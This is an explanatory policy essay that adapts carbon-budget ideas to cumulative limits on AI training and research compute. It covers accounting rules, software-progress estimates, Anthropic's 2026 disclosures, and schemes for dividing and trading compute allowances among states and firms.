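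Dean and Larsen classify uses in much the same way. They count as capabilities work anything that has a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety, and would have AI systems and people sort the jobs together. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't use the exempt compute in ways that improve capabilities much. That condition is hard to meet because a team that builds better tests for dangerous behaviour, for example, may also be building tests that other teams can train on.

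### How much each choice would capture

Anthropic has published more about its compute than most laboratories. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposed that developers report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI does, and how well people oversee their agents. It published its own figures and said it would expect them to shift if companies coordinated on pacing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6 percent of the company's research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, and research done by AI used about 12 percent.

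Both figures are shares of research compute only. The best evidence for the whole company is its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Most of it went to research and development, and the company estimated that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

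A rule that exempted only customer service would therefore have covered more than two thirds of the bill, or about $6 billion. If research took exactly two thirds, safety work would have come to 4 percent of all compute and AI-run research to 8 percent. These conversions are rough because they combine data from one week in July with a bill for the preceding six months, and because a dollar buys different amounts of computation depending on the chip and the contract. Still, they suggest that exempting genuine safety work would remove very little compute from a regulator's control, and that a budget covering only AI-run research would have left out most of what Anthropic spent on improving its models.

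The proportions are close to those in Dean and Larsen's example, where other research makes up 4 of the 68 research points, or about 6 percent. Applying the example to the baseline firm shows how long the same budget would last under different rules. The budget lasts ten years when every use counts. The last row assumes the firm completes one final run of 10^26 FLOP a year.

| Uses that the regulator charges for | Share of the firm's compute | Life of the budget |
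|---|---|---|
| Everything, including idle chips | 100% | 10 years |
| All active use | 93% | 11 years |
| All research, and customer traffic that the firm trains on | 70% | 14 years |
| Capabilities work only | 66% | 15 years |
| Final training runs only | 6% | about 160 years |

The first four rules differ little because a leading laboratory uses most of its compute for research. That could change as AI companies acquire more customers. For a company that used 80 percent of its compute to serve customers, a budget that counted only research would last five times as long as one that counted everything.

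How fast spending grows matters as much as how it is split. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was more than twice its quarterly average for the first half of the year, so a budget based on the first half would have run down at more than twice the expected rate that quarter.

### Whose budget pays

Each unit of compute also has to be assigned to someone, and carbon accounting has long dealt with this problem. Companies that follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used standard for corporate emissions, report three groups separately. Scope 1 is emissions from their own chimneys and vehicles, scope 2 is emissions from the electricity they buy, and scope 3 is everything else in their supply chains and in the use of their products. For countries, the choice is between production and consumption accounting. Official inventories use production accounting, which counts emissions where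 they occur. Consumption accounting assigns the emissions from making a Chinese television to the country whose residents buy it.

For an AI company, computation on its own chips is like scope 1 emissions, computation on rented chips is like scope 2, and the compute embodied in other people's models and data is like scope 3. One company's scope 3 emissions are another's scope 1, and this double counting does no harm in a sustainability report. But a budget that counted the same FLOP twice would use up allowances for computation that never happened, so each FLOP should count against exactly one party's allowance.

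When developers rent chips, ownership is a poor guide to whose budget the compute should count against. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute developers use from the compute they own, because some of them rent most of their capacity from cloud companies. Suppose the baseline firm is headquartered in country A, where it owns 40,000 of its H100-equivalents, and rents the other 60,000 in country B from a cloud company based in country C.

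| Rule | Charged to A | Charged to B | Charged to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | 6.3 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^26 | 0 |
| Who owns the chips | 6.3 × 10^26 | 0 | 9.5 × 10^26 |
| Who orders the work | 1.6 × 10^27 | 0 | 0 |

If only country A has a budget, the first two rules leave 60 percent of the firm's compute uncharged, and its allowances last two and a half times as long. This is like carbon leakage, in which factories move to countries where emissions are free, but it would happen faster with compute because a firm can rent chips abroad without building anything. Charging the compute to whoever orders the work prevents this. But a cloud company may know only the name on the account, which could be a subsidiary's, so the host country's records would still be useful for checking.

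A strict version of consumption accounting would go further and count compute against the final customer's country. When a user in India asks a Californian company's chatbot a question and a data centre in Texas computes the answer, the FLOP would come out of India's budget. This makes sense for answering users' questions, but it doesn't settle how to allocate the compute used in training, which benefits customers everywhere for years.

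A budget that applied only to the leading laboratories would also miss much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and the other best-funded developers together probably used less than half. It thought their share could become much larger within a few years.

Building on another company's model is the hardest case. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the company could normally use up to 10^25 FLOP on the modification without becoming a provider.

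A lifetime budget can't use this rule, because modifications below the one-third threshold would go uncounted. Suppose a developer publishes a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and ten companies each adapt it with another 10^24. The eleven companies have used 4 × 10^25 in total. Counting the model's whole history against each adapter would add 3.1 × 10^26 to the budget's tally, nearly eight times the actual computation. Counting only each company's new computation gives the right total. A rule that classifies models by capability should include the history, since an adapted model inherits the original's abilities. A government that wanted both a budget and a per-model threshold would need to keep two separate counts.

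Counting only new computation works as long as everyone who trains models has a budget. If the original developer has none, people who adapt its model benefit from compute that no budget counted, just as importers can buy goods with untaxed emissions from a country that doesn't tax carbon. The European Union addresses this for goods such as steel and cement with a border charge on the emissions from producing them. A similar charge on imported models would require knowing how much compute the foreign developer used, which the published weights don't show. The weights show the number of parameters, but the parameter method also requires the number of training tokens, which the developer may not have disclosed.

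## Setting the size of the total while software improves

A regulator could size a compute budget as climate scientists size a carbon budget, by working backwards from a limit, which here would be the most capable AI system it was willing to allow. It would need two numbers: the effective compute that this capability limit corresponds to, and the speed of software progress. If L is the limit in effective compute, measured with today's software, and A(t) is the software factor in year t, then

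physical compute allowed in year t = L ÷ A(t)

Both numbers are uncertain, and the divisor grows every year.

### From a capability limit to an amount of compute

The best public tool for the conversion comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, to place all the models on a single scale of capability. They then related each model's position on the scale to its training compute:

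capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k measures how much capability rises when a developer multiplies its compute, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. To separate k from software progress, Ho and colleagues needed models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same methods. They found enough data for only three families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168.

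On this scale the best models gained about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Suppose a government allows only one more gain of that size. Dividing 0.55 by a k of 0.168 gives 3.27, and e^3.27 is about 26, so the limit is about 26 times the effective compute behind today's best model. With the k of LLaMA 2 alone (0.20), the limit is 16 times that compute, and with the k of LLaMA 3.1 (0.12), it is 98 times. The highest limit is six times the lowest, a far wider spread than the likely range for TCRE, the warming per tonne of carbon dioxide.

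A government would also struggle to decide what score makes a model dangerous. Ho and colleagues warn that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that no single number fully describes what a model can do. A legislature is more likely to worry about abilities such as helping a novice build a weapon, and nobody knows what score corresponds to those.

### How fast software improves

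The usual historical figure for software improvement is threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimated how quickly the pre-training compute a language model needed to reach a given level of performance fell between 2012 and 2023. That rate is already fast for computer science, where better algorithms have often had the same effect as doubling the available compute every one to two years. The figure excludes gains from the later stages of training.

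Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate is higher, at about sixfold a year. They fixed k, calculated b for every model and measured how quickly b rose among the most capable models of each period. It rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6. When they instead followed the models with the best methods for their time, whether or not those were the most capable, the estimate was about ninefold. The first estimate ranges from no improvement to 50-fold and the second from threefold to 40-fold, mostly because k is uncertain. The LLaMA 3.1 family implies 20-fold a year, a figure the researchers distrusted but saw no strong reason to exclude.

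Progress has been even faster when measured by price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, its GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

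Using 13 as the software factor would be a mistake. Chips also do more computing per dollar each year, about 1.3 times as much according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and removing that effect brings 13 down to 10. Profit margins change too. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Their figure also measures the cost of running a model, which can fall steeply even if training it took as much compute as ever. The figure is more relevant to a budget that counts the compute used to serve customers, since it gives some idea of how much more work each FLOP does once a model is in use.

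*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of price declines, ranging from about threefold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

### Catching up is faster than leading

Much of this variation arises because some researchers measure how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has reached it, while others measure how much improved methods help a leading developer reach a capability that nobody has yet.

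Followers have an advantage because they know that the goal is achievable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can train on the output of the leader's model. Public data on models released between 2023 and 2025 suggest that the training compute needed to match a given score fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the results. These figures are rough, because estimates for individual scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold and because newer models shift some of the work from training to inference, which makes their training compute look lower. Roodman and Bye's prices also fall, by 75-fold a year for a newly reached level of performance and by 4.7-fold a year two years later. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

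Leading companies have no one to copy, and some of their software gains may depend on having ever more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a network processes each word fragment, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If a company finds such a method while its runs are small and measures the gain after they have grown, it will attribute to the method alone a gain that depended partly on the extra compute.

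Davidson shows how the scale of training affects a typical estimate of efficiency gains. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods appear to be about three times as efficient. The company could instead train a model with the new methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, the new methods are only 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

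Davidson thinks the bias is small, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. A shrinking budget would make runs smaller, though, and nobody has measured how much of today's progress would carry over to runs at a tenth or a hundredth of the current scale. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether efficiency rises faster in large runs, so they assumed that it rises equally fast at every scale. If it rises faster in large runs, a regulator using their sixfold figure would cut budgets more than necessary.

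The appropriate rate therefore depends on the budget's purpose. A regulator needs the frontier rate, which is probably nearer sixfold a year, to keep anyone from reaching a new capability, and the catch-up rate to stop an existing capability from spreading. If catch-up runs at 20-fold a year and budgets shrink only sixfold, a follower's compute budget more than triples each year relative to what it needs.

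### The disclosure that most Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often much less. These included some that advanced the frontier. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is mainly about whether laboratories should limit pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also argues in it that training compute has become a poor guide to capability. He writes that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives a detailed account in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

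Other people's estimates had been far higher. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that on November 30 Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP as about 100 times below the compute of leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 FLOP. A regulator who had based a budget on that figure would have allowed at least ten times too much compute for many of the year's Claude models.

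IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, and that rules should also consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

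The news alarmed some supporters of international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for most such proposals. The post's example was Plan A, which would publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training takes so little compute, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous much sooner than its designers assumed. Another user, 2001zhaozhao, replied that covert projects would be easier than the designers had modelled, so a pause could not last as long.

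As software improves, the number of places where a developer could hide a training run grows quickly. At the rate of 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per H100-hour used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 90 days needs about 26,000 H100s. If software improves sixfold a year, a developer could match the result with 4,300 chips after one year, about 700 after two years, and about 120 after three. Even at threefold a year, fewer than 1,000 chips would be enough after three years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded in 2025 that monitoring must either cover a large amount of compute from the start or expand over time.

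Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the compute behind large models, was less alarmed in his reply to backslashN. He noted that Anthropic had said "most", which leaves room for its largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He thinks the compute needed for dangerous capabilities is what matters for an agreement. If, as he guesses, Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods discovered since are three times as efficient, a developer still needs 10^26 FLOP to reproduce it today, and more to match later versions. He also noted that nobody outside Anthropic knows which kind of FLOP the company counted, and 8-bit and 16-bit operations give quite different totals.

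Nesov's argument implies more time for an agreement, but perhaps not much more. If software keeps improving, the 10^26 FLOP in his example also shrinks, and his figures imply a threefold gain within a year.

The episode makes a cumulative budget look better than a rule about single runs. Kaplan stressed that compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $110 million, or roughly 1 percent of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A budget that counted all research compute would cover much of the other 99 percent. However, the disclosure makes it harder to estimate how large the budget should be.

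### A budget that shrinks every year

The simplest capability limit is to keep things roughly where they are. Take the baseline firm, which uses 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP a year, and suppose that a regulator wants its yearly effective compute never to rise. If software improves by a factor of g each year, the firm's allowance must fall by the same factor. Adding up all the years, without end, gives

lifetime total = first year's allowance × g ÷ (g − 1)

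The table applies this to the three rates above, in FLOP.

| | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Year 2 | 5.3 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Year 3 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Year 4 | 5.9 × 10^25 | 7.4 × 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^23 |
| All years | 2.4 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
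| Total as a multiple of year 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.08 |
| Share of the total used in year 1 | 67% | 83% | 92% |

So even a firm that operates forever has a finite lifetime total in theory, but it would use nearly all of it in the first few years. If software improves sixfold a year, the firm could run only about 460 of its 100,000 chips in the fourth year. The remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C is about three years of current emissions, and emissions could stay within it by falling 32 percent a year, whereas the firm's compute would have to fall by 83 percent a year.

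The total alone doesn't enforce the limit, either. If the regulator issued all 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP on the first day and the firm saved them until the fourth year, when its software was 216 times as good, it would have about 260 times the effective compute that the limit allows in a year. The yearly schedule enforces the limit, but only if unspent allowances expire or lose value as software improves. Even then, it only limits how much effective compute the firm can put into one model within a year, so a firm that kept training the same model for four years could put in four times as much.

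A looser limit only delays the cuts. Suppose the regulator allows the extra 0.55 points of capability from the earlier example, treats this as permitting 26 times the firm's present yearly effective compute, and holds physical compute at today's level until software improvements bring the firm to that limit. If software improves sixfold a year, the firm can compute at its present rate for two years, at 72 percent of that rate in the third, and at 12 percent in the fourth. Its lifetime total of physical compute is then 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP, just under three years of present use.

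Errors in k and in the rate of software progress partly cancel. A low estimate of k makes the limit look further away in effective compute, but it also makes software progress look faster. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 points a year with training compute held fixed, so a firm would gain 0.55 points in a little under two years. Their range for the yearly rise is 0.1 to 0.5 points, so the same gain could take anywhere from about one year to more than five. This range is still wide, but much narrower than the one that comes from treating k and the rate of software progress separately.

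All these schedules assume the budget doesn't affect how fast software improves. It probably does, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Suppose labour stays constant, research keeps the same share of the firm's compute, and the formula gives the yearly growth rate of software quality. When compute falls to a sixth in the second year, software growth slows to 45 percent of its former rate, and quality rises about 2.2-fold that year instead of sixfold.

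The regulator could then cut the annual allowance more gently. The third year's allowance would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 4.4 × 10^25, and the fourth year's would be 6.9 × 10^25 instead of 7.4 × 10^24. The lifetime total would rise from 1.2 to about 1.4 times the first year's allowance, so the firm would still use 70 percent of the total in the first year. This result depends heavily on the assumption that labour stays constant, since AI systems that do research could add enough labour to replace much of the lost compute.

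### Revising the total

Any figure a regulator picks will soon be out of date, because the rate of software progress, unlike TCRE, can change. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change came around the time reasoning models appeared. A regulator who had set a budget at the start of 2024 based on the earlier trend would have had to revise it within a year or two.

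Errors in estimating software progress compound. If a regulator cuts budgets threefold a year while software improves sixfold, effective compute doubles every year and reaches eight times the limit by the fourth year. If software improves 13-fold, it reaches about 80 times the limit. If the regulator instead cuts budgets sixfold a year while software improves only threefold, the firm has an eighth of the intended effective compute by the fourth year. This harms the firm, but a later review can correct it by issuing more allowances. A review cannot undo a model that already exists. This is a reason to start with a high estimate of software progress and lower it later.

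Yearly reviews would also come too late. If software improves sixfold a year, 83 percent of the total has been issued by the first review, leaving only 17 percent open to change. Issuing the budget quarterly would help. The regulator would issue 4 × 10^26 FLOP in the first quarter and then cut the amount by 36 percent each quarter, for a lifetime total of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. This is less than the total under yearly issues because a yearly schedule ignores software improvement within the year, which a firm could use by waiting until December to train.

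Reviewers would need a reliable sign that the rate had changed. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and found that it could detect a doubling in the growth of capability within two to three months when every model sped up. But it raised false alarms in 38 percent of the simulations where nothing had changed. They recommend combining it with other evidence. A rule that cut budgets automatically at each alarm would often penalize firms when nothing had changed.

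Inside information would be better, but companies guard it closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence the evaluator found most informative, which Anthropic redacted, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR, which had seen the evidence, reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Under a compute budget, similar evidence would determine how much every holder could use, and a firm whose allowance fell by more than half would want to see it. The regulator might have to refuse, because disclosing it would speed up the firm's competitors.

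Revising the estimate of software progress can greatly change a firm's remaining budget. Suppose the baseline firm's regulator first estimates that software improves threefold a year, then raises the estimate to sixfold after the first year. The firm had expected 8 × 10^26 FLOP for the rest of its life and now gets 3.2 × 10^26, a cut of 60 percent. A revision from sixfold to threefold would instead have increased its remaining allowances 2.5-fold. Firms sign contracts for chips, buildings and power years ahead, and they could not sensibly plan them around a budget this uncertain.

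Firms would also react before each review. A revision can reduce the value of unused allowances but not of models already trained, so any firm that expects a cut has a reason to train as much as it can beforehand. The regulator could promise to apply revisions only to allowances not yet issued and to give a year's notice of each one. But if software improves 13-fold a year while the schedule still assumes sixfold, a year's delay lets effective compute rise to more than twice the limit.

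The regulator must also decide whose software to measure. A single industry-wide rate of improvement is too lenient for firms that improve faster than average. If each firm has its own rate, every efficiency gain it reports shrinks its budget, so its staff have a strong reason to report as few as possible.

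## Dividing the total and letting holders trade

A world compute budget can limit use only once governments agree how much of it each state and firm may use. Climate negotiators have argued for more than thirty years over how to divide emissions, and their sharing rules carry over to compute fairly well. Emissions trading is harder to copy, because who ends up with the allowances matters much more for compute than for emissions.

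### How states have tried to share carbon

*Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) lists the usual rules for dividing the total, including equal shares per person, shares based on past use, ability to pay, and development rights, which put poorer people's needs first. Another option is to auction the allowances.

Sharing by past use, or grandfathering, gives the most to whoever emitted the most. Few governments defend it as fair, but it has had the most influence. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set rich countries' targets as percentage changes from their own 1990 emissions, so heavy polluters kept large allowances. Grandfathering also affects some rules that aim to be fairer, because they set a change from a country's present emissions rather than a fixed amount. *Effects of emissions allocations and ambition assessments immediately based on equity* (2023) calls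 this influence of present emissions a "grandfathering" effect.

The best-known plan for equal shares came from the German government's scientific advisers on global change in 2009. They proposed dividing the carbon dioxide that the world could emit between 2010 and 2050 among countries in proportion to their 2010 populations. Countries would have had legally binding budgets and could have traded them under the supervision of a "world climate bank", according to Inside Climate News' *German Climate Council Proposes ‘Budget Approach’ to Global Emissions* (2009). At its emission rate at the time, the United States would have used up its share in about six years. The advisers had considered counting emissions from 1850 or 1990 but decided that this would leave industrialised countries with too small a budget, a choice that EcoEquity's *Solving the climate dilemma* (2009) called "an odd model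 of historical responsibility". The Copenhagen climate summit three months later adopted no such budget.

Under the ability-to-pay rule, richer countries make deeper cuts. *The effects of fair allocation principles on energy system model designs* (2024) notes the usual criticism that the rule is based only on present wealth, not on how countries acquired it. The European Union has used the rule among its own members, setting 2020 emissions targets for sectors outside its carbon market that ranged from a 20 percent cut for Denmark to a 20 percent increase for Bulgaria.

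Climate treaties have mostly accounted for need by exempting developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol gave these countries, including China, no binding targets. The US Senate had voted 95–0 against any treaty that did this a few months before the protocol was adopted, and the United States never ratified it. No treaty has ever auctioned emission rights to states, although the European Union has auctioned most allowances for power stations since 2013.

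The 2015 Paris Agreement has no formula for dividing emissions among countries, and each country chooses its own target. *Fairness, equity, and justice in the Paris Agreement* (2021) concludes that words like "equity" and "climate justice" have only procedural force in the climate agreements. In *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement* (2021), Dooley, Holz and colleagues argue that every calculation of a country's fair contribution involves a moral choice, and that some studies label rules favouring wealthy nations as "equity approaches".

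### Who would gain under each rule

The United States dominates AI compute far more than it ever dominated emissions. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production data to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving 18 percent for everyone else. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share of new compute was 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

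Suppose the world agrees on a budget of 10^30 FLOP. Leading chip designers had supplied about 20 million H100-equivalents when ChinaTalk published *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which cites Epoch AI for the figure. At 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per H100-hour, those chips would use up the budget in just over three years. The table divides the budget five ways, using rounded shares of world population (4 percent for the United States and 17 percent for China) and world income (26 and 17 percent).

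| Rule | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Ability to pay, as a cut from present use | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| Basic needs first, the remainder by past use | 56% | 12% | 33% |
| Equal shares per person | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| Ability to pay, with allowances per person falling as income rises | 0.5% | 13% | 86% |

In the second row, the United States cuts its compute by 60 percent and everyone else cuts theirs by 30 percent. The third row gives each of the world's 8.3 billion people ten chatbot answers a day for ten years. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) uses a figure of about 8 × 10^14 FLOP per answer for a model with half a trillion parameters. At that rate, the answers take 24 percent of the budget. The last row makes each person's allowance inversely proportional to their country's average income.

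Both ability-to-pay rows follow the same principle, but they give the United States very different shares. The first starts from present use and gives it most of the budget, while the second starts from population and gives it almost none. A negotiator could honestly call either one fair.

Equal shares would be the hardest rule for the United States to accept. At present rates it would use its lifetime share in about two months, while China's would last more than five years and the rest of the world's about fourteen. India alone would get about as much as China. Many countries in the rest of the world have few chips to use their allowances on, so they would mainly gain something to sell. *Equality, justice and feasibility*, a critique of the German plan, argues that the principle of equality is much more complicated than it first appears. For compute, one complication is that equal FLOP would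 still let the countries with the best software do far more.

Dividing the budget by past use would favour the United States, but the parties would first have to agree on how much compute China has used. China has 18 percent of the world's chips by number but 10 percent by performance, because it relies more on weaker chips. On a budget of 10^30 FLOP, that difference equals 800 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each. ChinaTalk estimates China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90 percent range 1.8 to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world's, including smuggled chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies use through the cloud. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. To claim allowances for those chips, China would have to admit to having them, and the United States would have to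 reward purchases that its export controls prohibit.

The start date for counting past use would matter less than it does for carbon. If the world's use of compute doubles every year, all the compute ever used is only twice the latest year's use, so even a rule that counted everything since 2010 would subtract little from countries' shares. But any baseline period used to set allowances must already be over when governments announce it. If they told firms that next year's use would determine their allowances, every firm would have a reason to run its chips as much as possible that year.

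At an auction, allowances would go to the highest bidders. American buyers made 78 percent of recent purchases, which is a rough guide to the share they would win, although export controls held down Chinese buying and an auction open to everyone might change that. The proceeds could be shared by a different rule, so that the United States would keep most of the compute and everyone else would be paid for giving it up. At an illustrative price of 50 cents per 10^18 FLOP, a little under half the cost of renting the chips, selling the whole budget would raise $500 billion. With a 78 percent share, American buyers would pay $390 billion of that. If governments then divided the proceeds equally among the world's people, each person would get about $60, and Americans would get back $20 billion in all.

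### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

Once a state has its share, it must divide that share among firms. The most direct proposal for firms that build advanced AI is Christoph's system of tradable permits, published in February 2026. A regulator first decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. It then caps the total compute for those runs in a given period and issues permits in units of compute, at least partly by auction. The evaluators' multiplier determines how many permits each developer needs, and developers can buy permits they lack or sell ones they don't need. Random audits and escalating penalties enforce the rules, since Christoph doesn't expect regulators to watch every run as it happens. The auction money would pay for auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them.

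The multiplier gives safety work a monetary value. Suppose permits cost 50 cents per 10^18 FLOP and two developers each want to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. One has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it pays $40 million. The other has a multiplier of 1.5 and pays $75 million. The second developer would save $35 million on this run alone by matching the first one's safeguards, so it should be willing to spend up to that much on them.

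But the multiplier also loosens the cap. If every developer improves and the average multiplier falls from 1 to 0.5, the same permits cover twice as many FLOP. Trade can have the same effect, because a permit covers more computation when a developer with a high multiplier sells it to one with a low multiplier. That may be acceptable for a limit on risk in a single period, but a lifetime total would no longer measure a physical quantity. The regulator could rescale the multipliers so that they always averaged 1, but each firm's costs would then depend on its rivals' test results.

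Christoph compares the scheme to banking rules, under which a bank must hold more capital against riskier loans. Regulators allowed large banks to calculate these risk weights with their own models, and many of the results were implausibly low. In 2017 the world's banking supervisors agreed that banks using their own models must count total risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5 percent of the standard figure. A compute regulator would probably need a similar floor, and evaluators whom the developers can't choose.

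Christoph also warns that developers could split a large job into pieces that each fall below the threshold. A budget that counts all research compute avoids this problem because it has no threshold. His other concerns apply to a budget too, including the danger that governments use the monitoring system to spy on private research.

### Bornstein and Bedi's market for inference

Bornstein and Bedi published their proposal in January 2026, and the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted it as a *Position* paper that year. The proposal covers only inference for customers, because they think a cap on all compute would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". They aim to reduce AI's energy use and to help universities and small companies compete with the largest firms. They treat safety only as a possible side benefit of leaving less power in the hands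 of a few companies.

Each year the regulator would give allowances free of charge to every company above a certain size:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP the company uses for inference. The benchmark is the power that the regulator thinks one FLOP should take. Existing carbon markets base benchmarks on 90 percent of average efficiency or on the best tenth of producers. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator can raise it to discourage a company from moving abroad, or lower it to penalize dirty energy, past violations or monopolistic conduct.

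Suppose two companies each have an output of 10^27 FLOP. One uses 20 percent less power per FLOP than the benchmark, so it needs only 80 percent of its allowances and can sell the rest or save them for later years. The other uses 25 percent more power per FLOP than the benchmark, so its allowances cover only 8 × 10^26 FLOP and it must buy more or compute less. Small, efficient companies would earn income by selling spare allowances.

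A company that serves more customers gets more allowances when the regulator updates its figures, so the scheme is closer to an efficiency standard than to a fixed total. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to become stricter each year and the total number of FLOP to fall as a result. But the compute a company can do equals output × benchmark × assistance factor, divided by the power it needs per FLOP. If the benchmark tightens only as fast as chips improve, the permitted compute stays the same.

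They also offer a proof that trade makes companies compute less. Let x be the FLOP a company uses in a year and a the cost of each one. More compute reduces a model's errors, which they write as 1/x^k, where k is a positive number. The company therefore chooses x to maximise

−1/x^k − a·x

and the best choice is

x* = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

With a market, the company can sell any allowance it doesn't use at a price b. Each FLOP it uses now costs a in electricity and equipment and also b in lost sales, so the best choice becomes

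x* = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is always smaller, because b is greater than zero. If allowances cost 45 percent as much as the compute itself, as in the earlier auction, a company with k = 1 computes 17 percent less. With k = 0.1, where extra compute brings only slow improvement, it computes 29 percent less.

The formula for x* does not include the size of the company's allocation. A company with many free allowances sells more of them or buys fewer, so it ends up richer, but it does the same amount of computing as it would with none. The allocation rules for firms and states would then mainly affect how money is distributed among them.

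The proof makes strong assumptions. It covers a single year, so it leaves out saving allowances for later years. It assumes that cost per FLOP is constant and that a company's own trading doesn't affect the price. It also takes a positive price as given. In a real market the price depends on the cap, and if the regulator hands out more allowances than companies want, the price falls to zero and they compute as much as before. Europe's carbon market began with this kind of excess. So the reduction in compute comes from a tight cap, and the theorem describes how one company responds to the resulting price.

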